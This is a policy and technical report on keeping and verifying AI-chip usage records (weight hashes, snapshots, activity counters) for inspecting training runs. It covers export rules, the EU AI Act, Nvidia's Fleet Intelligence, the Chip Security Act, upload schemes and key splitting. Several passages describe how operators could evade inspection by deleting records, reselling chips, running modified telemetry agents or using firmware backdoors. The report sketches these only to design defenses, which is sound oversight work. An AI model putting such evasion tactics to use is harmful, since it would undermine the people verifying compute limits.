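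The time allowed for bringing a case often determines how long companies must keep records. After Congress extended the limit for sanctions cases from five years to ten in 2024, the US Treasury's sanctions office extended its record-keeping requirement to ten years. By the same reasoning, if a regulator could bring a case five years after a training run, the AI chips' usage records would have to be kept for at least five years.

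Some data centers have stricter duties. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a 2024 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, lets approved foreign data centers receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, four government departments must approve each data center, and operators may have to agree to on-site compliance reviews. Avellar and Grunewald add that these data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An inspector could use the logs to choose which chips to sample, but would need another record to learn how those chips had been used.

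The terms of this program may have changed. BIS updated the authorization in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced. The November 2026 rule removes most of that system.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US export controls covered shipping a chip but generally not renting its computing power over the internet. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an official opinion from 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it could not have imported without a license.

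The new rule narrows this gap by requiring a license for data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese and other restricted companies. An H100 is rated at nearly 16,000 units of total processing performance, so the threshold of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. At full speed, that many chips would perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about five months.

If a data center goes over the threshold after the chips arrive, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires its owner or operator to get a license. Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads through a network.

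A data center that wants to show it stayed below the threshold will need a history of how much capacity each customer had and who owned each customer at the time. Billing records may be enough, but their accuracy depends on the data center's honesty. A usage record could help check the capacity figures, but it could not identify the customer's parent company.

The rule's explicit reporting duty is much narrower. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, with an exception for companies that are based in the United States or have a US parent. To use the exception, whoever exports or transfers the chips must report to BIS.

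Another BIS rule, from January 2026, requires applicants for certain chip export licenses to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. The list helps BIS decide whether to approve an export, but because BIS collects it before the chips leave the country, an inspector could not use it to find out what those users later ran.

### The EU AI Act

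The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically while they operate. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

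These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The logs show how a finished system behaved, for example when someone used it and what data it checked. They would not help an inspector identify a training run on a particular chip. Six months is also shorter than the 210-day minimum.

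The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant because the technical documentation must include the amount of computation used for training. Article 54 requires the EU representative of a foreign developer to keep a copy of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. No law requires the developer to keep chip records that support its FLOP figure. If those records are kept for 575 days, a regulator who questions the figure in the fourth year will have nothing to check it against. Activity counters kept for five years would at least show whether the declared chips had done too little work, or far too much, for the figure to be true.

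### The case for deleting sooner

Cost is probably the weakest reason to keep the records for less time, since storing even five years of snapshots would cost a few percent of the chips' price.

Theft is more serious, because transcripts include full copies of the model. Without an inspection regime, an operator might delete most of its intermediate checkpoints within weeks. Requiring it to keep them for years gives thieves more time and more checkpoints to steal. A single snapshot is less valuable because it contains only part of a model, but someone who stole enough snapshots from the same run might be able to assemble a usable version.

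The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the files and keeping them offline. But it must protect the keys for the whole period. If it loses a key, an inspector may treat the file as missing.

Data-protection law also favors shorter periods. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and training data often includes names, messages and photographs. A person can also ask a company to erase their data. If the operator removes the data from a transcript, an inspector can no longer repeat that part of the training exactly. The GDPR makes an exception for data that EU or national law requires a company to keep. A private contract or a foreign regulator's request would not normally qualify, so a chip-inspection regime in Europe should set its retention periods in law. Hashes and activity counters raise fewer problems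 because they need not contain personal data.

Staged deletion answers most of these objections, because the files that thieves and privacy regulators care about can go first. It could work like this:

1. The operator keeps everything until the inspector has checked the round's sample and the time for disputes has passed.
2. If the run was declared, the inspector signs a statement that gives the hash of a recent checkpoint and the FLOP used up to that point. The operator can then delete the earlier parts of the transcript.
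3. The operator deletes most of the old snapshots and keeps the random sample that the inspector chose.
4. After 575 days, the operator merges the minute-by-minute counter records into hourly totals. These take up about 0.6 MB per chip per year and still show how use varied during the day.

The second step allows the most sensitive files to be deleted up to a year earlier, but it requires the inspector to check long runs while they are in progress. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because nobody can apply a better test to files that have been deleted. Until the tests for transcripts improve, inspectors should probably approve deletion only for runs well below the limit.

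The inspector only needs to detect when the operator deletes records too early, and the hashes make this possible. It does not need proof that the operator has deleted anything, because the operator is the one who benefits from deletion.

### Holds during an investigation

A hold is an order to stop deleting records that may be relevant to an investigation. US export law already has one in section 762.6. Once a government agency asks for a record, formally or informally, the company may not destroy it without the agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends.

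A chip-inspection regime could make holds automatic. When an inspector questions a record, the operator would have to stop deleting related files until the case is closed. Otherwise the operator could delay its answers until the evidence was deleted. The 180 days for disputes would still be useful, because an inspector often can't tell at first which records matter. A suspicious snapshot from one chip may lead to hundreds of other chips that held the rest of the model, and without the 180 days, their snapshots might already be gone.

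The chip will keep overwriting old activity-counter records during an investigation. The smallest flash parts store only 91 days of records, less than half the 210-day minimum. The operator would have to copy the log elsewhere regularly, and a hold would apply to the copies.

The cost of a hold depends on its scope. A single copy of one year's snapshots from the whole fleet needs about $7.3 million of drives, while a hold on 3,900 chips would cost about $285,000. An inspector from a rival country could also use broad holds to keep an operator's secrets in storage indefinitely. Holds should therefore name particular chips and dates, and expire after a fixed time unless an independent body renews them.

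Announcing a hold also lets the operator know it is under suspicion. The operator might then decide that destroying the files is less risky than handing them over, so the inspector should collect the relevant hashes before announcing the hold.

### When a chip is resold

When an owner resells a chip, the on-chip log goes to the buyer, but the snapshots and transcripts stay with the seller. If the seller can wipe the log before the sale, it can also use resale to get rid of evidence. For example, an operator could use 3,900 chips for a 30-day run and sell them the next day.

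Inspectors would struggle to follow the chips afterward. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market in which a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Foreign resellers remain subject to US export law, but tracing a chip through them may require access to company records abroad and help from foreign governments. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips.

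Collecting the log before the sale would be much easier. The chip would sign a final copy with its serial number and the current value of its monotonic counter, and the seller would send this copy to the inspector. The registry would record the new owner only after the inspector received the copy. The copies from all 3,900 chips, each with three years of hashes, would total less than 117 MB.

The seller would still have to keep its snapshots and transcripts for the full period. The buyer should not have to answer for work done before the sale, so the final copy would mark where the buyer's responsibility begins. The old hashes could stay on the chip, since the buyer can't learn anything about the seller's models from them. The seller's activity counters reveal more, so the firmware could erase them once the inspector confirms receipt. The monotonic counter must never restart from zero, because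 the chip would then look just like one whose owner had erased its history.

The same procedure would work for chips that an operator scraps or returns for repair, as long as the chip can still send a final copy of its records. If a chip fails without warning, the inspector would have to rely on any copies already stored elsewhere.

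## Should chips send their records continuously or keep them for an inspector?

A record that leaves the data center quickly is hard for the operator to destroy, but the link that carries it could also leak secrets or let attackers in. Part of the choice depends on how much data there is. With one 64-byte counter record a minute, 100,000 chips need

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 64 \times 8 \text{ bits}}{60 \text{ s}} \approx 0.85 \text{ Mbit/s},$$

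which is less than a typical video call. Copying each chip's full 80 GB of memory every ten days needs

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 80 \times 10^9 \times 8 \text{ bits}}{864{,}000 \text{ s}} \approx 74 \text{ Gbit/s},$$

or most of a 100 Gbit/s line, day and night.

A faster link also makes theft easier. The last column below shows how long a hacker who had taken over the link would need to send out a stolen 1 TB model.

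| What the fleet uploads | Speed needed | Time to send out a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 256-byte hash entry per chip every ten days | About 240 bit/s | Over 1,000 years |
| 64-byte counter record per chip every minute | 0.85 Mbit/s | About three and a half months |
| 80 GB memory copy per chip every ten days | 74 Gbit/s | Under two minutes |

Memory copies should therefore stay on site whatever the arrangement. The operator could send the smaller records over a link with a hardware speed limit, so that even someone who controlled the servers could not copy a model out through it quickly enough to be useful.

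### Four arrangements

Under continuous upload, the chip's firmware signs each record and the host server passes it to a relay machine, which sends it to an archive outside the operator's control, all within about a minute. An inspector watching the counters could notice within days that 3,900 chips were running at a steady, high rate, and could demand their snapshots while the run was still going. If a chip fails, only the last minute of its records is lost. But the data center needs a permanent outside connection, and the archive would show minute by minute how busy a country's AI industry was. Foreign states would probably like this arrangement least. A site with no outside connection could join only through a data diode, which lets data out but not in.

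Under periodic upload, the servers save the records and the relay sends them in batches, perhaps once a day. A day of counter records from the whole fleet is 9.2 GB and takes about ten minutes to send at 123 Mbit/s. The operator's staff can look through a batch before it is sent, and an isolated site can send it out on a disk. The inspector learns of a problem up to a day later, which matters little for a run of 30 days. If a chip fails, up to a day of its counter records may be lost. The chance that the failed chip held an unsent hash is about 5%, or 28% if the uploads are weekly.

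If chips keep their records for an inspector, no records leave the site until the inspector arrives and reads them. Attackers have no network link to exploit, and isolated data centers pose no special problem. The host state has to let inspectors in, but it can see exactly what they take away. The drawbacks are delay and loss. An operator could start a 30-day run the day after one visit and finish it before the next, so inspectors might discover the run but could not interrupt it. Inspectors would also read only a sample of the chips. At 1,000 chips per round, they would reach the average chip once every eight years, far longer than a chip stays in use. When a chip failed, its only log would usually be lost.

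In the mixed form, each chip uploads its signed hashes once a day, and the operator's disks keep the snapshots and counter records. The chip can also combine each day's counter records into a single top hash and upload that, which adds only about 2.4 kbit/s for the whole fleet. Very little evidence is then lost if a chip fails. However, an inspector can't spot suspicious activity in a list of hashes and has to ask for the originals.

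Even hashes can leak information. A model answering customers' questions has fixed weights, so every chip with the same shard would send the same hash each time. Anyone with access to the archive could count the chips serving each model, and might recognize a public model by hashing its published weights. To prevent this, the firmware could add a new random number to each copy before hashing it, and store that number with the copy.

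| Arrangement | Delay before an inspector can act | Lost if a chip fails | Exposure to hacking | Isolated data centers | Acceptability to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous upload | Minutes | About a minute of records | Highest | Only with a data diode | Lowest |
| Daily upload | A day | Up to a day of records | Moderate | On a disk | Low, unless it trusts the archive |
| Storage until collection | 30 days or more | Everything not yet collected | None through a network | Yes | Good for secrecy, but requires visits |
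| Hashes uploaded daily, originals on site | A day, plus the time to get the originals | Up to a day of hashes | Low | On a disk | Probably the best of the uploads |

The mixed form seems best for the operator with 100,000 chips because it protects nearly as much evidence as continuous upload and reveals much less. Sending counter records continuously would be worth the extra exposure mainly under a strict treaty, where inspectors may need to stop a run before it finishes.

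### Making the chip wait for a reply

Under any upload scheme, an operator can unplug a cable and blame the network for the missing records. To close this loophole, Shavit proposes keeping the chip frozen after each snapshot until the server acknowledges the hash, so the chip can never get more than one hash ahead of the archive.

The server has to include the hash in its reply and sign it, or the operator could replay an old reply. The chip must also still be waiting after it loses power, or the operator could release it by switching it off and on again. This variant does not work at a site that uses a data diode to let data out but not in, because the diode would block the replies.

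When the network is working, waiting for a reply slows a run only slightly. If a reply takes 0.2 seconds, a run on 3,900 chips loses about 0.1% of its time, because some chip in the run takes a snapshot every 222 seconds on average. A run on all 100,000 chips would have a snapshot every 8.6 seconds and lose about 2%.

An outage is much more expensive. The chips in a training run work in step, so the whole run stops when one takes a snapshot and gets no reply. The costs below are based on the $25,000 price of a chip spread over three years of use, and exclude electricity and staff.

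| Chips in the run | Average time from outage to standstill | Cost of idle chips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | 3.7 minutes | $3,700 |
| 38,600 | 22 seconds | $37,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.6 seconds | $95,000 |

A day's outage could therefore waste $2.3 million of the fleet's working life. Training software also often treats a chip that stops responding for several minutes as broken, and the run then crashes and has to restart from its last checkpoint. An outage would do less harm if the chips worked independently, since only about 400 of the 100,000 would take a snapshot in the first hour.

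If many countries used the same archive, its failure would stop large training runs in all of them within minutes. An attacker could cause this by flooding the archive with traffic, and the archive's operator could cause it by refusing to reply.

A grace period would remove most of this danger, and a time limit works better than a limit on unacknowledged hashes. If chips froze only after seven days without a reply, short outages would not stop them. An operator who cut the link on purpose would delay the evidence by a week, but the hashes would still be on the chips. If each chip instead stored three unacknowledged hashes and froze at the fourth, the average chip would take 40 days to freeze, but in a run on 3,900 chips, one would probably take its fourth snapshot within about three days and stop the rest.

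### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest real system to continuous upload is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia built to help customers keep their GPUs running well. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and made it generally available for free in May 2026.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, to help combat smuggling. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the new measures depart from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as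 many as in the worked example, so collecting telemetry on this scale is practical.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, said the company would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped honest customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried that the new US rules would slow down business with those customers.

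The service relies on an agent, a small program on the host server. NVIDIA (2026) says that the agent uses less than 100 MB of memory and under 1% of the processor's time, and that it reads data without changing the system. The agent keeps its measurements in a local database and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Its code is open source, so customers can check what it collects.

NVIDIA publishes the full list of what its agent collects. The agent records some details once per machine and again after any change, such as the GPUs' serial numbers, the driver and firmware versions, and the server's network addresses. It then regularly sends more than 50 measurements, including power draw, temperature, memory use, errors, traffic between chips, and the share of time that the tensor cores are active. Tensor cores are the parts of a GPU that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. If each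 of 100,000 chips sent 55 eight-byte measurements a minute, the total would be about 6 Mbit/s, which is still a very modest load.

In offline mode, the agent writes its data to local text files in CSV or JSON format. This would suit an isolated data center, but anyone with access to the files can edit them. Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature shows that nobody has changed the report since Nvidia issued it, but the report will still be wrong if the agent sent false data.

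NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. The default is long enough to detect a run, which requires 210 days of retention, but too short to work out the total FLOP of a year-long run, which requires 575 days. An inspection regime could not let the operator control this setting.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service shows when each machine last reported. Since version 1.7, customers have been able to have it automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set time, though this option is off by default. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the service keeps an audit trail of these removals, and removed machines still appear in the inventory and error reports. An inspector would want any chip log to keep records of removed chips in the same way, because otherwise an operator could get a chip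 off the records by unplugging it for long enough.

The release notes also describe faults that an inspector might mistake for cheating. The agent failed to send a server's initial details because one GPU was not visible to the software. The service showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. A hung driver could also stop the agent from exporting data. Nvidia has fixed all three faults, but a new logging system would presumably have its own.

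For attestation, a separate Nvidia service compares the GPU's signed statement with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The H100 is from the older Hopper generation, so an operator with 100,000 H100s could send telemetry but could not use Fleet Intelligence to prove which firmware its chips were running.

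EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the service locates chips using telemetry and the delay in communications. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away a chip can be. Voltgrid News, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reports an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to show whether a chip is in the right building.

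### What Fleet Intelligence can't show about training

The agent does not collect weights, hashes of weights, or FLOP totals. An inspector could roughly estimate the computing done from the tensor-core measurements. For example, if they showed 40% activity for 30 days, about 9,600 chips could have reached $10^{25}$ FLOP. Steady activity and heavy traffic on thousands of chips would suggest training. But serving a large model to customers also spreads work over many chips, and nothing in the telemetry would tie the chips to a particular model.

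The accuracy of the numbers also depends on the operator's honesty. Because the code is open, an operator could build a modified agent that reported low chip activity during a training run. Attestation would not expose this, since it checks the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the software on the host. One of the measurements is the energy a GPU has used since the driver was last reloaded, so an operator could easily reset it by reloading the driver.

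An operator could also install the agent on only some of its servers. Comparing the reported serial numbers with a registry of chips would reveal which chips were not reporting, if the registry was complete.

Fleet Intelligence could still become part of a better system. Its software already runs on the servers and connects to a central service, and it can verify firmware on the newest chips. Nvidia would need to add a signed log in the firmware and send the hashes to an archive that the inspector trusts. It has not announced a plan to do this.

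### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon legally require chip tracking, which is now a company policy. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to PolicyRisk. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve. The bill has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, but it had not become law as of December 5.

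The main provisions of the March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), leave open the choice between uploading data and sending inspectors. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must help verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. It can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option.

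The Secretary would also have a year to issue a rule requiring companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. The rule would have to allow reasonable time for checks and repairs. This is one of the few places where lawmakers have considered what should happen when a chip's evidence is missing.

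None of this requires a log of what a chip has computed. The closest provision is the assessment of stronger mechanisms, which could include workload verification. The original bill gave the Secretary one year for that assessment, but Rehman notes that the March text allows two. The Secretary could then take another two years to require any of the mechanisms, so a requirement might not come until the end of 2030. The timetable may change again, since Huizenga's later *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would start the assessment on the day of enactment.

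Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that "periodic" audits are not necessarily random, and that an operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Random or short-notice visits would prevent this. A Secretary who chose audits could probably require such visits by regulation.

### Industry objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in a March 2026 letter, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry lobbyists also argue that the requirements would hold back American chipmakers.

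The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, said Nvidia's staff had privately agreed they could build it, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The company has since announced that it will require a location tool for some customers. This shows that software can track chips when customers cooperate, but not that it can stop determined smugglers.

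Cost is a more reasonable concern. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the costs of bills for Congress, found that the act would impose a mandate on companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a license. Some firms expect to benefit, however. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, citing NBC News, reports that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote in support of the act, arguing that it would make American chipmakers more competitive. A tracking requirement could also bring those six companies customers.

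### Backdoors and kill switches

Tracking also worries the countries that buy the chips. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia's representatives over US plans for location tracking and over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quotes a senior US official as saying that possible software or physical changes to chips were under discussion.

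Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, and repeated this when it announced Fleet Intelligence. It says Fleet Intelligence is different because it is software that customers choose to install. That argument became weaker in November 2026, at least for neoclouds outside the United States, because they will no longer have a choice.

The bill's supporters reply that it does not call for backdoors. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the text "may not be construed as requiring" such features. This wording would stop officials from using the act to demand a kill switch, but a chipmaker could still add one for other reasons, so it is narrower than the ban the group describes. On a separate page, the group notes that companies, not the government, would verify the locations, and that on-site audits would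 suit data centers with no outside connection.

Foreign buyers have some reason to doubt these assurances. Reuters reported that Foster's early plan would have told regulators to write rules for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Shavit's acknowledgment scheme has a similar effect, since whoever controls the server can stop a large training run within minutes by withholding replies. Beijing would be hard to convince that a server in the United States with this power was only an archive. The log would look much less threatening without the acknowledgments, or with a long grace period and a server that both sides run.

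Fear of spying is harder to settle, because Shavit's firmware reads the chip's memory, as a spy would want to. Opening the host agent's code helps only with the host agent, since the firmware below it could still hide something. But the operator has the full snapshot, so it could check what leaves the building by computing the hash itself and confirming that the 32 bytes in the upload are that hash. This check matters even on a very slow link, because 32 bytes is enough to hold an encryption key.

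The signature needs a similar check. Many signature methods include a random number, which malicious firmware could choose to smuggle out a few bits at a time. The designers could use a method that always gives the same signature for the same message, but the operator can't confirm that the firmware followed it without the chip's secret key. A safer design would have the operator contribute to the random number and let the operator check afterward that the chip used that contribution.

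## Who should hold the records, and who may read them?

Control over a record consists of four powers: to store it, decrypt it, order someone to produce it, and delete it. In most companies, one department has all four. An inspection regime can divide them so that no party can both read an operator's secrets and destroy the evidence. For example, a neutral archive could store encrypted snapshots for years without learning anything about the model.

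Whoever holds the only copy of a decryption key can effectively delete an encrypted file by destroying the key, because the file then becomes permanently unreadable. Rules against deletion therefore have to cover keys as well as files.

Snapshots and transcripts need encryption most because they contain the model. Hashes can be left unencrypted, provided the firmware adds a random number to each memory copy before hashing it. Activity counters need encryption less than snapshots and transcripts but more than hashes, because they reveal how busy the operator is but little about its methods.

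### Operators, chipmakers and regulators

Each chip signs its records, so most holders can't alter them without anyone noticing. They can still lose, hide or leak them.

The operator already has its own models and training data, so it can store the large snapshot files without anyone else gaining access to them. But it also has the strongest motive to delete an incriminating one. If someone else stores the hashes, any snapshot the operator deletes will leave behind a hash with no matching file.

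Many operators rent their chips to other companies and should not be able to read those companies' models. In these cases, the customer would hold the key, and the operator would store files it can't open. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests something similar for the data that customers send to a finished model. Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request, while small customers could state that their data complied with the rules. But a small customer might not notice if the operator used a smaller model than it claimed, which would leave some computing power unaccounted for.

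A chipmaker can also hold records, as Nvidia does with the telemetry from Fleet Intelligence. The chipmaker has no training run to hide, but it would lose sales if a record led to a large customer being banned. It could learn a lot from the records about its customers' plans, and some customers design competing chips. More seriously, it may be able to forge records, because it writes the firmware and might have copies of the chips' secret keys. Shavit warns that a chipmaker and an operator could collude to build firmware with a backdoor that turns off logging.

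Chips that generate their keys internally would reduce this risk, as would open-source security hardware, which outsiders can check for backdoors. Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such design, Caliptra. Foreign buyers may still object to a chipmaker holding their records. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for other suppliers if they worry about built-in telemetry and US oversight. A chipmaker therefore seems a poor choice as the only holder of the records.

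A national regulator doesn't sell chips and can punish an operator that withholds records. But officials could pass a company's secrets to a domestic competitor or an intelligence agency. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the ways authorities could misuse verification. Any order to open confidential files should therefore require approval from a court or another independent body.

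Regulators may also lack the staff to use the records they collect. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year, while companies export millions of controlled items. The same source cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, at least as many as the operator in the worked example owns. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald argue that even this would not fully close the gap. An agency with so few inspectors could easily store the hashes from every AI chip in the country but would struggle to investigate suspicious cases.

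### Accredited auditors

Private auditors could do much of this work. A proposal by Grunewald and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would require companies that import certain controlled goods to hire an export auditor. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their audit plans and penalize auditors who failed to carry them out. It could make an audit a condition of a license, or exempt audited exports from needing a license. Auditors would report evidence of violations to BIS.

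For AI chips, an auditor would visit a data center, count the servers and examine a few at random. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips, costing about $2.5 million a year, would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This assumes auditors visit sites with more chips more often. At the same rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would receive seven inspections a month and pay about $250,000 a year, or 0.01% of what its chips cost. BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program and six to 14 to run it, although the proposal describes these staffing figures as highly uncertain.

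These estimates cover checking where the chips are and who has them. Reading the chips' logs would take longer and require different skills. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS does not yet have an accreditation system even for the simpler job.

The main weakness of the proposal is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to overlook problems, and one that also works for the client's competitors might leak what it learns. The threat of penalties helps only if BIS finds out about bad audits. BIS could assign auditors at random, pay them from a shared fund and repeat some of their inspections. The proposal would also allow BIS to accredit manufacturers, but BIS should think carefully before doing so, because a chipmaker would then be auditing its own customers.

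An auditor doesn't need to keep the records it reads. It could store a signed report and the hashes of the files it examined. BIS could then repeat the audit later, and hackers wouldn't have another collection of secrets to steal.

### The inspection body in the draft treaty

An international body has no models of its own to protect, but it depends on member states for money and staff, and those states may want the staff to pass on secrets or ignore violations. The November 2025 draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how hard it is to make such a body independent. Its Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would pay the body's regular budget and have the power to appoint and recall its director. Either country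 could veto the body's decisions.

The body would see far more than Shavit's inspector. A country would have to give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data before any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, which the fleet in the worked example could complete in under two minutes. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take away data or storage devices, but the body could demand checkpoints, including the finished model. Countries would also send the body an updated register of their chip clusters every 90 days.

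The draft requires the body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. These two rules are hard to reconcile. The advantage of unfiltered sharing is that neither country has to trust the body's staff to report honestly. But if a French company had to hand over a checkpoint, the draft, read literally, would entitle both countries to a copy, and France would have good reason to reject such a treaty. Limiting unfiltered sharing to hashes, totals and test results would let both countries check the body's work without receiving anyone's models.

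In practice, reaching an agreement also requires confidentiality. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that past verification methods had to avoid leaks that created serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. It counts any access beyond what verification requires as a leak, even if the information never becomes public. By that standard, the draft's unfiltered sharing probably allows too much access.

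### Copies held by rivals and keys split between them

Two rival countries could each keep a full copy of the hashes from both countries' chips. If one country deleted an entry, the other would still have it, and neither could forge an entry without a chip's secret key. When the copies differ, an inspector can therefore accept every validly signed entry from either copy. A country that had stolen a chip's key could still add a false entry to frame its rival. If the false entry had the same counter value as a real one, the inspector would see the conflict and could compare both entries with the log on the chip itself.

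This works for hashes because they take up so little space and reveal so little. Giving a rival readable copies of snapshots would be reckless. Those need encryption, and several parties can share control of the key through a standard method called secret sharing. To split a key $K$ so that any two of three holders can recover it, software picks a random number $a$ and a large prime $p$, and calculates

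$$f(x) = K + ax \pmod p.$$

The three holders receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$ respectively, which are points on a line. Any two of these points determine the line's value at zero, $f(0)$, which is the key $K$. For example, the first two holders can calculate $K = 2f(1) - f(2)$. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits a single point equally well.

The table shows how the choice of split affects the risks. It assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share during the retention period and a 5% chance of leaking it, and that these events are independent.

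| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can decrypt | Chance that leaks reveal the key |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In a diplomatic crisis, allied countries might all refuse to use their shares, so the risks would not be independent. The choice of holders also matters a great deal. Suppose the operator's government, the inspector's government and a neutral country each have one share, and any two shares can open a file. The inspector's government and the neutral country could then open one over the operator's objections. That makes the evidence more useful, but the operator's government may never agree to this arrangement. If all three shares were required, it could block any investigation.

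*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, such as disabling chips. Splitting the keys to the records among several parties would apply the same rule to reading them.

An operator could cheat by encrypting random numbers instead of the real snapshot, and nobody would know until they opened the file. In every round, the inspector should therefore have some files opened in a secure place and compare their hashes with those from the chips. If one file in ten were fake, opening 30 at random would reveal the fraud 96% of the time.

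For the operator with 100,000 chips, the four powers could be divided as follows:

| Record | Who stores it | Who can decrypt it | Who can order its production | Who approves deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Both sides' archives | Anyone with access, as they are not encrypted | No order needed | Both sides |
| Activity counters | Operator | Operator | Inspector, for named chips and dates | Inspector |
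| Snapshots | Operator, with a random sample at a neutral archive | Any two of three key holders | A court or treaty panel | Inspector, after the time for disputes |
| Transcripts | Operator | Operator | A court or treaty panel | Inspector, after the time for disputes |

The random sample could be the 1% of snapshots that the inspector chooses to keep for five years. Storing it in the neutral archive would take about $365,000 worth of drives, at $25 per terabyte. Only the operator keeps the transcripts, because nobody else should have a complete copy of a model, even an encrypted one.

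### Graded access

Most inspections should not require anyone to read a confidential file. The inspector can start with records that reveal little and ask for more after finding a discrepancy.

| Level | What the inspector receives | What is needed to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Hashes and daily totals | Nothing further |
| Detailed | Minute-by-minute counters and job lists for certain chips | A discrepancy and a written reason |
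| Confidential | Test results from snapshots and transcripts, but not the files | An unexplained discrepancy or random selection |
| Direct reading | Supervised access to the files | A failed test and approval from a court or treaty panel |

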